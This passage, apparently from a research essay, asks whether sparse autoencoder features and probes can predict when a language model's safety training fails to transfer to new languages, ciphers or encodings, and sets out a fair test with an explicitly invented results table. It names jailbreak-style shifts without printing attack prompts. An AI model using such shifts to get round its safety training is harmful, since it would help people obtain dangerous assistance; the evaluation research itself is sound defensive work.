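Both studies make held-out predictions about known attacks, but a developer could not use either to predict a kind of failure that no model has yet shown. Helm and colleagues do set a demanding standard for internal methods, because anyone can already estimate a model's vulnerability quite well by running 50 prompts through it.

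### Features as a test set for safety

Testers can only count a model's answers to requests that someone has thought to try. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), which reported sparse autoencoder results for Claude 3 Sonnet, raised the hope that features could serve as a test set for safety and reveal problems that ordinary testing had missed. The researchers trained autoencoders with up to 34 million features on the model's middle layer. Many features were active for the same concept in several languages, and some were also active for pictures of it, although the researchers had trained the autoencoders only on text.

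That result suggests a way to predict transfer failures. An investigator could find features that are active for dangerous requests in English, then check whether they are also active for the same requests in a new language or in a picture. If they aren't, the investigator would predict a representation failure before seeing any of the model's answers.

This approach would miss action failures, where the harm features are active but the model still answers. Templeton and colleagues warn against reading much into a feature's existence, since knowing about lies is different from lying. They also describe their set of features as incomplete, so a missing feature may reflect a gap in the autoencoder rather than in the model. Anthropic's later work on Haiku showed that feature names can also mislead. Researchers therefore still need to test the approach by recording predictions based on the features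 and then comparing them with the model's answers.

### Designing a fair test

Researchers should first write down the prediction and its threshold, such as that a change in format will raise the share of harmful answers by at least 20 percentage points over plain English. They also have to fix the layer, token, probe and cutoff using only shifts they already know about. Cutoffs can transfer badly. In *Measuring the Wrong Thing*, one that kept false alarms at a chosen level on familiar prompts caught only 3 percent of harmful prompts on WildJailbreak, while the best cutoff with the same limit on false alarms would have caught 25 percent.

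Someone outside the team should then choose the new shifts. With an open model such as OLMo, that person can check that the safety data contains nothing similar. Each shift should apply to harmless requests as well as harmful ones. *Measuring the Wrong Thing* reports a score that seemed to detect harm with an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.89 when only the harmful prompts were encoded, but it was detecting the encoding. When both kinds were encoded, the AUROC fell to between 0.50 and 0.52.

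The internal prediction should also be compared with a behavioral one. Mismatched generalization, for example, predicts a failure if the model can restate harmless requests in the new format but its safety data has no examples of that format. Whoever judges the answers should not know what either method predicted, and should count garbled answers separately from refusals and harmful help.

As an invented example, suppose an outsider chooses 20 new shifts, and 8 of them cause failures by the threshold above. The table shows how three rules might have performed.

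| Rule (invented results) | Failures predicted | Correct | False alarms | Failures missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal measurements | 9 | 7 | 2 | 1 |
| Mismatched generalization | 13 | 7 | 6 | 1 |
| Predict failure every time | 20 | 8 | 12 | 0 |

The internal and behavioral rules each caught seven failures, but the internal rule raised two false alarms and the behavioral rule raised six. A warning from the internal rule was correct 78 percent of the time (7 of 9), compared with 54 percent for the behavioral rule (7 of 13). Counting only the failures caught would miss this difference and make the last rule look best.

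Twenty shifts are still too few to be confident about the difference. Suppose that both rules miss the same failure and share one false alarm. They then disagree on six shifts, and the internal rule is right on five of them. If each rule were equally likely to be right whenever they disagreed, the chance of a split at least this uneven would be

$$\frac{2\left[\binom{6}{0}+\binom{6}{1}\right]}{2^6} = 0.22$$

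With 60 shifts and the same proportions, the internal rule would be right in 15 of 18 disagreements, and the chance of doing that well by luck would fall below 1 percent. Adding more prompts to each shift wouldn't have this effect, because the prediction is about shifts. The shifts must also be reasonably independent. Ten ciphers that all replace one letter with another may provide little more evidence than one. In *Measuring the Wrong Thing*, 23 comparisons amounted to about 2.5 independent ones because they shared requests.

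If the outsider picks new ciphers and languages, this test measures held-out prediction, because the researchers already know that ciphers and languages can cause failures. The test also leaves open whether internal methods are needed. Once someone has chosen a shift and written the prompts, a tester can usually run the model and count the harmful answers, which is simpler than measuring activations.

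To test forecasts, the researchers would have to choose the shifts themselves. Two teams could get the same model and the same amount of time, but only one could see the model's activations. Each team would submit ten kinds of failure that nobody had reported and predict the rate of harmful answers for each, before either team generated any such answers. A judge would compare the entries with a list of known failures fixed in advance, so that a known failure in a new language or cipher didn't count as a new kind. If the team with access to activations correctly predicted more failures with no more false alarms, and did so again with other models, that access would have improved its forecasts beyond what outside testing alone allowed.
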